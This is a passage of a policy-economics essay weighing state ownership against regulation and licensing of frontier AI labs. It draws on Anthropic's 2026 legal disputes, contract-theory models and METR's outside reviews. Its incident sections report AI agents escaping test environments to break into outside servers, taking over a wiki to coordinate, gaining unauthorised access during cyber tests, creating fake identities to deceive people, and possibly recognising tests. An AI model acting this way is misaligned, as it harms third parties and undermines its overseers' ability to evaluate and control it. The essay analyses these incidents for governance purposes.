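The department had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and the Fifth by denying it the procedure required before such a penalty. She also found that the designation was arbitrary and violated the statute it was based on. By then the government had backed away from its main argument, that Anthropic might have hidden access to Claude once the military had installed it.

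Under Lin's ruling, the department may still choose whichever AI supplier it likes. She faulted officials for not showing an urgent need to act before Anthropic could respond, which suggests that a regulator facing a real emergency could act first and hold the hearing later.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

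The judges disagreed about what counts as a supply chain risk. The statute refers to sabotage, malicious functions and other ways of manipulating a system. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority decided that the statute could apply to a company with no bad intent. CCIA is a trade association that supported Anthropic in court. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, wrote that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

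For other developers, this disagreement matters more than Anthropic's lost contracts. If the majority's reading stands, a company that openly limits what the military may do with its model risks exclusion for enforcing the limit. CCIA expects the ruling to make commercial technology firms less certain about working with the national security agencies. If Henderson's reading prevails, the department can still buy elsewhere, but it will have a weaker threat in negotiations.

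Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lin's ruling remained in effect after the appeals court's September decision, so one designation is unlawful for now and the other stands.

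The government wanted to remove the two restrictions the private company favored, and its aim was military use, not safety. The department did have an argument, since software that refuses a lawful order in the middle of an operation could also get people killed. But the case is poor evidence that giving a government more control over a lab would make the lab more cautious. Public ownership would have made it easier for the department to remove limits that the developer considered essential.

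### An export order and a delayed training run

In June 2026, the US government temporarily restricted Fable 5, using a different power over Anthropic for a reason closer to safety. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer.

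The legal basis was export control. The Commerce Department can send a company a letter telling it that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. It has sent such letters fairly regularly to firms selling chips to China, as Just Security explains, but never one this broad for AI models. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of the law. An essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that the order fits the export rules badly, partly because it targeted the models themselves without identifying any controlled item they would produce.

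The order lasted less than three weeks. The Commerce Department ended it on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

A state owner could hardly have withdrawn the models faster. In the table's terms, a power like this might raise the regulator's chance of acting in time from 0.5 to 0.9, which would cut ownership's advantage from $10 million to $2 million even if a state owner always acted in time. But the table doesn't measure whether the action is right. The government's letter gave no details of the danger, and Anthropic said the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

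Such a power also weakens the protection private ownership is supposed to give. Bloomberg Law described growing concern among developers and their customers about the government's willingness to intervene. The Cairo Review warns that each expansion of Washington's leverage makes openly available models more attractive, particularly Chinese ones, because customers see them as less exposed to sudden American decisions. A state that relies on emergency powers therefore takes on some of the disadvantages of ownership, since developers have to plan for intervention whether or not the state owns them.

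The Cairo Review concludes that the struggle has shifted from ownership to authority. That seems largely right for decisions about who may use a model, but less convincing for what happens inside a lab. The supply chain designation and the export order affected Anthropic's customers, its contracts and some of its employees' access to models. Neither let an official choose the head of the safety team or move computing power from training to testing.

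Decisions about when to train also belong to this internal side. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November 2026, that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, until January, while the company improved security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted it, and SB 53 did not require it. Anthropic was using its residual control as a private owner, and it remained free to change the date. In a state-owned lab, a minister could have ordered the same delay or told the managers to start on time.

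## What the regulator cannot see, and whether owning the lab would reveal it

Whoever has the right to delay a model still has to know whether a delay is warranted. A minister and a regulator both depend largely on what the people running the lab tell them, and those people may have reasons to withhold information.

Economists divide what outsiders can't see into hidden information and hidden effort. Hidden information is what only one side knows, such as the safety team's knowledge of how to read its own biological test results. Hidden effort is conduct that outsiders can't observe, such as how hard the team looked for dangerous answers before it stopped. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, because a clean test report may come from a safe model or from a team that gave up early.

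### A cost that outsiders see only in total

Laffont and Tirole's 1993 book combines both problems in one model. A firm does a job for the government at a cost of C = β − e, where β is what the job would cost if the managers made no special effort and e is the amount their effort saves. The managers know both β and e, but the government sees only C, so it can't tell whether a bill of $97 million reflects a hard job run well or an easy job run badly.

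Let β be equally likely to take any value from $100 million to $110 million. Let ψ(e) = e²/2 be the burden of effort on the managers, expressed in money, with money measured in units of $10 million. Saving $10 million then imposes a burden on them equivalent to $5 million, and each dollar is harder to save than the last. Ideally, they would keep saving until the last dollar saved takes a dollar's worth of effort, or ψ′(e) = 1. Here that happens at e = 1, a saving of $10 million.

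A government that knew β would ask for that saving and compensate the managers for their effort. Without knowing β, it has to rely on what they report. Managers whose job would cost $105 million can report $106 million, save $1 million less and blame the difference on the job. If the government pays them as if they had saved the full $10 million, the lie is worth almost $1 million to them. To get honest reports, the government must pay managers at least as much extra as they could gain by lying. This extra pay is their information rent. Managers with the easiest jobs get the largest rent because they have the most room to exaggerate.

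The government can shrink the rent by asking for less effort from managers who report a hard job, because pretending to have one is then less rewarding. How far it should go depends on λ, the damage that taxation does to the economy for each dollar raised. With λ = 0.3, a dollar of public money costs society $1.30. The best level of effort satisfies

(1 + λ)(1 − ψ′(e)) = λ(F/f)ψ″(e).

The left side is society's gain from slightly more effort by managers with a particular β. The right side is the cost of the extra rent that this creates for everyone with an easier job. F is the probability that β is at or below the value in question, f is the probability density at that value, and ψ″(e) is the rate at which saving another dollar gets harder. Dividing both sides by 1 + λ gives Laffont and Tirole's rule for a public firm:

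ψ′(e) = 1 − [λ/(1 + λ)](F/f)ψ″(e).

In the example, ψ′(e) is e, ψ″(e) is 1, and F/f is 0.5 for a job in the middle of the range. Effort is therefore 1 − (0.3/1.3) × 0.5, or about 0.88, so the managers save $8.8 million instead of $10 million. They also keep a rent of about $4.1 million, even though the government owns the firm. Ownership changed who receives the profits, but the minister still does not know β.

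### Managers with two masters

The managers of a regulated private firm answer to shareholders as well as to a regulator. Neither can see β or e, and each offers the managers its own incentive scheme. Both try to hold down the managers' rent by weakening the reward for effort, and neither takes account of what this costs the other. Laffont and Tirole find that the shortfall in effort is then larger by a factor of 2 − τ, where τ is the tax rate on shareholders:

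ψ′(e) = 1 − (2 − τ)[λ/(1 + λ)](F/f)ψ″(e).

If τ were 1, the state would take everything the shareholders earned, and the rule would be the same as for a public firm. If τ were 0, the shortfall would double. With τ = 0.3, effort in the middle of the range is about 0.80. The table gives figures for the easiest, middle and hardest jobs, in millions of dollars.

| Cost before effort (β) | Saving in a public firm | Saving in a regulated private firm | Managers' rent in the public firm |
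|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 8.8 |
| 105 | 8.8 | 8.0 | 4.1 |
| 110 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 0 |

The public firm does slightly better. The private firm's managers save $0.8 million less on the middle job, but they also work less hard, which offsets most of the loss. Once their effort is counted, the private firm's disadvantage is about $125,000 on a $105 million job and about $500,000 on the hardest job.

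Schmidt objects that Laffont and Tirole's model doesn't let the regulator and the shareholders agree on a joint incentive scheme for the managers. If it did, some of the private firm's disadvantage would presumably disappear. Laffont and Tirole also weigh that disadvantage against the investment that state ownership discourages.

### When the hidden result is safety

The government in this model can observe C, but it has no comparable figure for the safety of an AI model. This difference changes which of the conclusions hold.

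The information rent remains whoever owns the lab, because managers who know more than the officials above them can still exaggerate the difficulty of their job. A head of safety who wants a bigger budget or a later deadline has good reason to do so. The formulas for effort don't apply, because they assume that the government can measure the result it rewards.

The ranking of the two firms on cost control also can't be carried over to safety. Shareholders and regulators both want lower costs, but they may want opposite things when a safety test would delay a launch. Rewards for cutting costs also become dangerous when managers can save money by skipping tests. In the middle of the range, the public firm's managers keep about 88 cents of each dollar they save, and the private firm's keep about 80 cents. If nobody would notice that a $2 million test had been dropped, the public firm's managers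 would gain almost $1.8 million by dropping it and the private firm's would gain $1.6 million. The stronger incentive to control costs therefore gives the public firm's managers slightly more reason to skip the test.

One remedy is to reward cost-cutting less. A government that owns a lab can do this by paying the managers a flat salary. In a private lab, shareholders can restore the incentive with stock options or a launch bonus, and a regulator would not normally have a say in either. This favours ownership, although a flat salary only removes a reason to neglect safety and doesn't give anyone a reason to work on it.

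### Schmidt's informed owner

Laffont and Tirole assume that a minister who owns a firm sees no more than a regulator would, but Schmidt assumes that whoever owns the firm learns its costs. Owners have access to the accounting system and choose how to treat depreciation and what one division charges another, so they can shape what outsiders learn. Schmidt treats this access as part of residual control, which a contract can't hand to an outsider, and suggests that the British government probably found it harder to learn about British Telecom after selling it.

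In his model, the government first decides who will own the firm. The manager then chooses how much effort to put into making future work cheaper. Costs turn out low or high, and the owner learns which. The government decides how much work to pay for only after that, because no contract could have covered that decision at the start.

Suppose the work is safety testing, and y units of it are worth $(20y − y²/2) million to the public. Each unit will cost either $8 million or $10 million. A government that knows the cost buys 12 units at $8 million each, for a net benefit of $72 million, or 10 units at $10 million each, for a net benefit of $50 million. The probability of the lower cost is 0.2, but the manager could raise it to 0.5 through effort they would pay $3 million to avoid.

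The manager of a state-owned lab has no reason to make that effort, because the manager's wage is fixed and the government will see the cost, buy the right amount of testing and cover the bill whatever happens. Officials would like to threaten a budget cut if costs are high, but everyone knows they will still want the testing then. Economists call this a soft budget constraint. The expected benefit is 0.2 × 72 + 0.8 × 50, or $54.4 million.

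A private owner-manager, by contrast, knows what testing costs, and the government doesn't. An owner with low costs could claim that they were high and collect $10 million for each unit that costs $8 million. The government limits this by buying only 8 units from anyone who reports the high cost. An owner with low costs still gets a rent of 8 × $2 million, or $16 million, which the government has to pay to get an honest report. Effort raises the chance of earning that rent by 0.3, which is worth $4.8 million to the owner. The effort costs only $3 million, so the owner makes it.

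Eight units of expensive testing bring a net benefit of $48 million, so the expected benefit under private ownership is 0.5 × 72 + 0.5 × 48 − 3, or $57 million. The rent costs the government nothing overall, because buyers pay for it in advance when they buy the firm. In this example, the government gains $2.6 million by not knowing the firm's costs.

Smaller returns to effort reverse the result. If $0.5 million of effort raised the chance of the low cost only from 0.45 to 0.5, the state-owned lab would be ahead by $59.9 million to $59.5 million. The loss from giving up two units of expensive testing would then exceed the gain from the extra effort. Schmidt shows more generally that private ownership is better if the gain from effort exceeds the loss from buying too little.

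Both effects in that comparison could be large for frontier AI. Better testing tools might make every later model cheaper to check, and buying too little testing might leave a catastrophic hazard in place. The theoretical model doesn't determine which effect is larger. Shapiro and Willig give another reason to limit what officials know about a firm, since a regulator with less information finds it harder to use the firm for private ends.

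Schmidt acknowledges that he assumed, rather than derived, that an owner has better information than a regulator. The assumption is plausible for a factory's accounts, but less obviously true of a lab whose managers may not know what their own model can do. The importance of the owner's advantage also depends on what a regulator can find out without owning the lab.

### What companies disclose

The simplest way for a regulator to get information is to make the company report what it knows, as SB 53 does. The law can punish false statements, but a report can't reveal the results of tests nobody ran. A developer that would have to report a dangerous finding therefore has some reason not to look for one, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether it looked.

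Companies also choose how to word what they disclose. In August 2026 Anthropic released a public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of its models. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public version described AI's acceleration of the company's own research as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a speed-up of more than 2 plausible. Outside evaluators who read the private version calculated that one of its leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

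The public sentence was not false, but it gave readers a firmer impression than the company's staff had, and a regulator with only the public version could not have known this.

A regulator may also learn of an incident long after the company does. In 2026 OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to collaborate on tasks. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody 2026) reports that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it became public. A deadline for reporting incidents helps only if someone can later establish when the company found out and whether it recognised the event as an incident.

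### Outside evaluation

A regulator can also send someone to check. The most detailed recent examples of outside checks come from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models with the developers' consent and has no public authority.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The three METR researchers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, without access to its systems, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

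Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. If they are right, the risk may not stay low as models improve.

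Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report led the reviewers to think that its monitoring of its models, in particular, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report could have agreed with the overall verdict and still overestimated Anthropic's ability to notice if that verdict became wrong.

METR had already disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk in the February 2026 edition. That review, too, drew on non-public materials. But evaluators who work from a developer's own report can spot weak arguments more easily than omitted facts.

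Government bodies can test AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government-funded evaluator, tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Moody reports that agents in the tests created fake human identities to deceive people.

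AISI published its findings on 4 August. Without owning Anthropic, it found behaviour that disclosure rules might not have revealed. But the incident also casts some doubt on official competence, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. That was its standard practice for cyber testing at the time, but no longer is.

A test of this kind shows what a model did on particular tasks, but provides little evidence of how carefully the developer trained it. A developer could give an evaluator access too late for the results to affect a launch, or prepare a model for the tests the developer expects. The model may also behave differently if it detects a test. Anthropic's risk report lists as one of its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

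### Inspectors who stay

An evaluator who works inside the company can see more than one who receives a report. In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He cited the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team has, along with company hardware and workspace.

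Three weeks later METR published two results of its closer access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for this risk. METR reached that view using the private report and extensive other data that the public has never seen.

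Anthropic could still limit the evidence METR made public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

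A regulator with a duty of confidentiality could read the evidence without passing it to rivals, so protecting it from rivals is no reason to withhold it from the regulator. The redactions are therefore a weak argument for ownership and a better one for giving public inspectors a legal right to see what METR saw with Anthropic's permission.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will, and the two organisations are too close socially. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff.

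A law could address the power to withdraw access by making it a crime or a licence breach to shut inspectors out. It would do less about social ties, because government inspectors who spent years in one company's offices could make friends there too, and might hope for a job. This is one route to regulatory capture, in which a regulator drifts towards serving the organisations it regulates.

The capacity to inspect AI labs depends partly on money. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which may be more than a small public agency could raise. Government institutes have to recruit from the same small group of specialists as the labs, usually on public salaries. There is also a lot of material to check. AISI's finding came from 43 runs of a model, whereas Anthropic later searched hundreds of millions of records for similar incidents.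 A ministry that owned a lab would also need people who could read such records, unless it was content to rely on summaries from the lab's managers.

### Employees who speak up

Employees know things that an inspector wouldn't think to ask about. A researcher can tell a regulator in one message which test to examine or which meeting to ask about. A developer can stop such messages with confidentiality rules and dismissals. Legal protection for whistleblowers is meant to make that harder.

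A dispute at OpenAI illustrates the difficulty. In July 2026 a large group of the company's AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October that OpenAI had fired three of its safety researchers, allegedly for giving confidential material to an outside safety group.

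The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied misconduct in an open letter on 8 October. Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it fired him over the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can be monitored. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

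OpenAI replied the next day in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say what information the researchers had mishandled.

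Outsiders can't tell which account is true without seeing what the researchers sent and what the policies allowed. A company does need to keep some secrets, including from organisations it works with, and an employee who cares about safety can still break a reasonable rule. But a company that wanted to punish an employee for being candid would probably also say the employee had broken a rule. A court applying a whistleblower law would have to determine the employer's motive, which is very hard to verify.

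Other employees will react to the dismissals regardless of who is right. The three researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and to work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. If a researcher believes a badly worded message to an evaluator could get her fired, she will send fewer messages, and METR or a regulator will learn less. A law could reduce that fear by naming the bodies to which employees may always send safety information, regardless of company policy. She would then only need to know who she was writing to, and a court would have less to establish about motives.

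### Comparing rival firms

A regulator that can't tell whether a firm's costs are reasonable can compare them with other firms' costs. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985), Andrei Shleifer proposes paying each firm based on the average cost of comparable firms, excluding its own cost.

Suppose three labs run the same safety tests, at costs of $40 million, $44 million and $60 million, and the regulator pays each lab the average of the other two labs' costs. The first lab gets $52 million and makes a profit of $12 million. The second gets $50 million. The third gets $42 million and loses $18 million. If the third lab finds a way to save $10 million, its payment stays the same and it keeps the whole saving. This rule gives every lab a full incentive to cut costs, even though the regulator doesn't know what the tests ought to cost.

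Comparing labs also reduces the information rent in Laffont and Tirole's model. If the regulator could tell from other labs' costs that β lay between $100 million and $102 million, the managers would have much less room to exaggerate. In the middle of that narrower range, F/f is 0.1 instead of 0.5, and effort in a regulated private firm rises from 0.80 to 0.96. Effort in a state-owned lab with no rivals to compare it with would stay at 0.88. With these numbers, the regulated private firm does better once comparison narrows the range of plausible costs by more than about 41 per cent.

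Merging every frontier developer into one state-owned lab would therefore remove a source of information, but nationalising only one of them would not. A government could also divide its lab into competing teams, though teams with the same employer might not compete very hard.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside frontier developers, is the closest thing so far to a yardstick for AI safety. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the same period. An evaluator who has seen four companies' monitoring systems can tell when one is unusually weak, and has reason to doubt a manager who says nothing better is possible.

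Shleifer's scheme works only if the firms are in similar circumstances, and a lab can always argue that its models or customers are different. Firms could also collude by all overspending on the same work. A further weakness for safety is that a comparison shows which lab is worst but not whether the best one is safe enough. If four developers use similar tests, they may all miss the same hazard, and each would then look normal beside the others.

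### What a ministry would have known

A ministry that owned Anthropic could have read the private risk report, including the examples that changed METR's view of the company's monitoring. It would have known more than a regulator restricted to public documents. Its advantage over a regulator with resident inspectors is less clear, because six outsiders with no ownership stake obtained much of the same information.

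The OpenAI wiki case is more favourable to ownership. If managers knew about the incident for months, an owner could have insisted on being told, and could have dismissed them for their silence without proving that they had broken a rule. But the ministry would first have had to suspect that something had happened. Managers who feared for their budget or their jobs would have had some of the same reasons to hide it from a minister as from a regulator.

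In at least one recent case, a lab's own managers didn't know what its models had done. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what the models did. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts from other tests that also had internet access, and one of these contained a fourth incident, from January.

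Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access, and the company found no further incidents of similar or worse severity. Anthropic came across the missing set in August while it was gathering transcripts for METR. An owner with every legal right to the company's records would therefore have had the January transcript for about seven months without knowing about it.

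Knowing the facts would not have settled how to interpret them. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later retreated from that position, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A minister would probably have received a similar explanation from the same people. Officials without their own technical staff would have found it hard to dispute, whether the government owned the company or regulated it.

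Unlike a regulator, an owner chooses the head of safety and can therefore direct the search for information. This helps reveal hidden effort more than hidden information. The owner's appointee can decide when a team stops testing, whereas an inspector can only ask why it stopped after two weeks. However, the appointee will soon know more than the minister and may come to want a larger budget or a year without trouble. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, the head of safety will then be earning an information rent from the minister.

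## Rules and licences set before harm occurs

However much a regulator knows about a model, it needs legal authority to act before the model hurts anyone. Rules and licences can both provide that authority, but they place the burden of proof on different parties in doubtful cases. A developer may do anything a rule doesn't forbid, and the state has to prove a breach. If the developer needs a licence, it must convince an official before it can proceed.

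In the ambiguous biological test, a rule against releasing dangerous models would probably let the company go ahead, because the state couldn't prove a breach while the experts disagreed. A licensing official could refuse approval until the company produced better evidence, without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

### From application to withdrawal

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how oversight of frontier developers could grow in stages from notification to full permission. Together, these stages make up a licence that begins before training.

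The developer first tells the regulator that it is planning a large training run. It applies this early because thieves can steal a model, and employees can misuse it, before it is released. Nobody can yet measure what the model will be able to do, so the regulator uses computing power as a rough guide to which runs deserve attention.

The developer then submits evidence. Belfield suggests a safety case, a structured argument that an activity is acceptably safe, like those that operators of nuclear power plants have to prepare. It would cover the capabilities the developer expects, its security and its plans for testing. This gives the developer less reason to withhold what it knows, because the regulator is more likely to refuse an application with little evidence.

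Officials can then approve the run, refuse it or ask for more evidence, and they decide again when the developer wants to release the finished model. At that second decision, which Belfield calls a release gate, they could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. They could also attach conditions, such as limiting the model to vetted users for six months. Officials write these conditions for one model after seeing its results, which legislators can't do in a statute.

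Monitoring follows approval, and one method Belfield describes would check for secret training runs by sending mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an unreported run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

Finally, the state can suspend or withdraw the licence. Belfield proposes backing this up by controlling access to advanced chips, so that a company that rejected oversight couldn't get enough of them to train a frontier model.

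A licence of this kind gives the state part of the residual control over a developer without the state having to buy it. Suppose the publisher in Grossman and Hart's example didn't own the press but could forbid any print run. It could stop the printer from running off extra copies but couldn't make it print them. Likewise, a licensing official can keep a model off the market but can't order the developer to build a safer one.

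Still, the power to veto a release can give the state influence over how a company is run. A developer for which a release is worth $2 billion will accept almost any condition that costs less, even moving fifty researchers to the safety team. How much control this gives the state depends on how freely the official may refuse. If the law lists the only grounds for refusal and none applies, she has to approve the release, and the licence works much like a rule. Wider discretion gives her power closer to an owner's but exposes developers to a greater risk of hold-up.

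### Five safety duties

Whether a rule can replace state ownership depends on what the state wants the developer to do. The easiest duty to enforce is probably securing the model's weights, the numbers set during training, because anyone who copies them has the model. An inspector can check who has access to the weights and hire people to try to break in. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third level of a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A regulator could require companies to reach it by a fixed date and test whether they had. An owner would have to run the same tests, so a rule can protect the weights about as well as ownership can.

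A regulator can only partly verify how well an AI system was tested before release. A rule can name the test, fix the scoring and require someone other than the developer to run it, but it can't require the testers to be curious. A team that meets the standard may ignore an odd result that a more determined team would have investigated for a month. An owner that can identify the more determined team can appoint it.

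An incident usually leaves a record, but it is harder to prove when the company knew about it. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a 15-day reporting deadline that starts when a developer discovers either the incident or facts that give it reasonable grounds to believe one has happened. A prosecutor could then rely on an entry in the company's logs instead of having to show what a manager believed. Whether a lab is regulated or state-owned, it cannot report an incident that nobody there has noticed.

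Auditors can add up a developer's spending on safety research more easily than they can tell what counts as safety research. Suppose a law requires a developer to spend $300 million a year and it already spends $100 million. If it relabels $150 million of work on making its models follow instructions, which it would have done anyway because customers like the results, the law adds only $50 million of new research. A rule can secure the total, at least on paper, but a state owner could also direct how the lab spends the money by choosing the research director and the projects.

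Rules do least to ensure that a company responds well to an ambiguous warning. A law can require the company to convene a committee and record its reasons, but a careless company could do both with little thought. A licence helps in part, because an official can delay the release while doubts remain. But the owner still decides who should work on the problem and what other work they should drop. State ownership therefore makes the most difference for this duty, provided that the state's officials have better judgement, or more concern for outsiders, than the managers they overrule.

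### A licensing decision in numbers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, comes close to giving a formula for deciding whether to release a model. It would treat a developer's precautions as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

Suppose a new model would bring the public $10 billion in benefits. If it is dangerous, it would also cause $1 trillion in harm. If p is the probability that it is dangerous, approving it has an expected value of 10 − 1,000p, in billions of dollars. An official should therefore approve it only if p is below 1%.

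Suppose also that 5% of such models are dangerous. With no other evidence, the official should refuse, because the expected harm is $50 billion. Now suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous, and 5 of those pass. Of the 950 safe models, 855 pass. A model that passes therefore has a 5/860, or about 0.6%, chance of being dangerous, so the official should approve it.

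If the developer can instead run three independent tests and report only the best result, a dangerous model gets through unless all three tests catch it. The probability that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. About 14 of the 50 dangerous models and 949 of the 950 safe ones then have a pass to report. A model with a reported pass has about a 1.4% chance of being dangerous, so approving it is the wrong decision. An official who knows that the developer reports selectively should refuse every application, but the public then loses the benefits of the safe models.

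The table gives the average result per application, counting a refusal as zero.

| What the official goes by | Approved, per 1,000 models | Dangerous models among them | Average net benefit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 860 | 5 | 3.6 |
| Best of three, taken at face value | 963 | 14 | −3.9 |
| All three results, with at least two passes | 925 | 1.4 | 7.8 |

The extra tests are worth more than $4 billion if the developer can't hide its failures, but otherwise they do damage. A rule can prevent developers from hiding failures by making them register every safety test before they run it and submit every result. An inspector with access to the company's computing logs could look for unregistered tests. A government that owned the lab would need the same rule, because a lab head who wanted to launch on time would have the same reason to show the minister only the best result.

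The case for approval is fragile even with honest reporting. One pass would no longer justify approval if more than about 8% of models were dangerous, or if the test missed more than about 17% of dangerous models, which might happen if models learned to recognise tests. Real tests may also share blind spots, in which case three passes would provide little more evidence than one. And nobody has a track record from which to calculate the assumed 5% rate of dangerous models.

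### The law in December 2026

The European Union has the broadest powers now in force. Its AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and heavier duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents. They don't need permission to release a model, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

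California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, takes effect in January 2027. Just Security notes that neither law lets a regulator halt a release or requires substantive safeguards.

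No federal statute requires a licence either. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, told agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on a classified measure of their cyberattack capability, so the scheme may not cover a model whose only danger is biological. The order states that nothing in the section on this scheme authorises a mandatory licence.

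Ten days later, the government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a de facto licensing regime. More recently, Hashim and colleagues report, a White House task force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. These developers face many of the risks of licensing without the procedure, because no statute specifies what evidence they must submit or on what grounds officials may refuse. An article in Lawfare argues that if Washington is going to switch models on and off, Congress has to supply the standards and the process.

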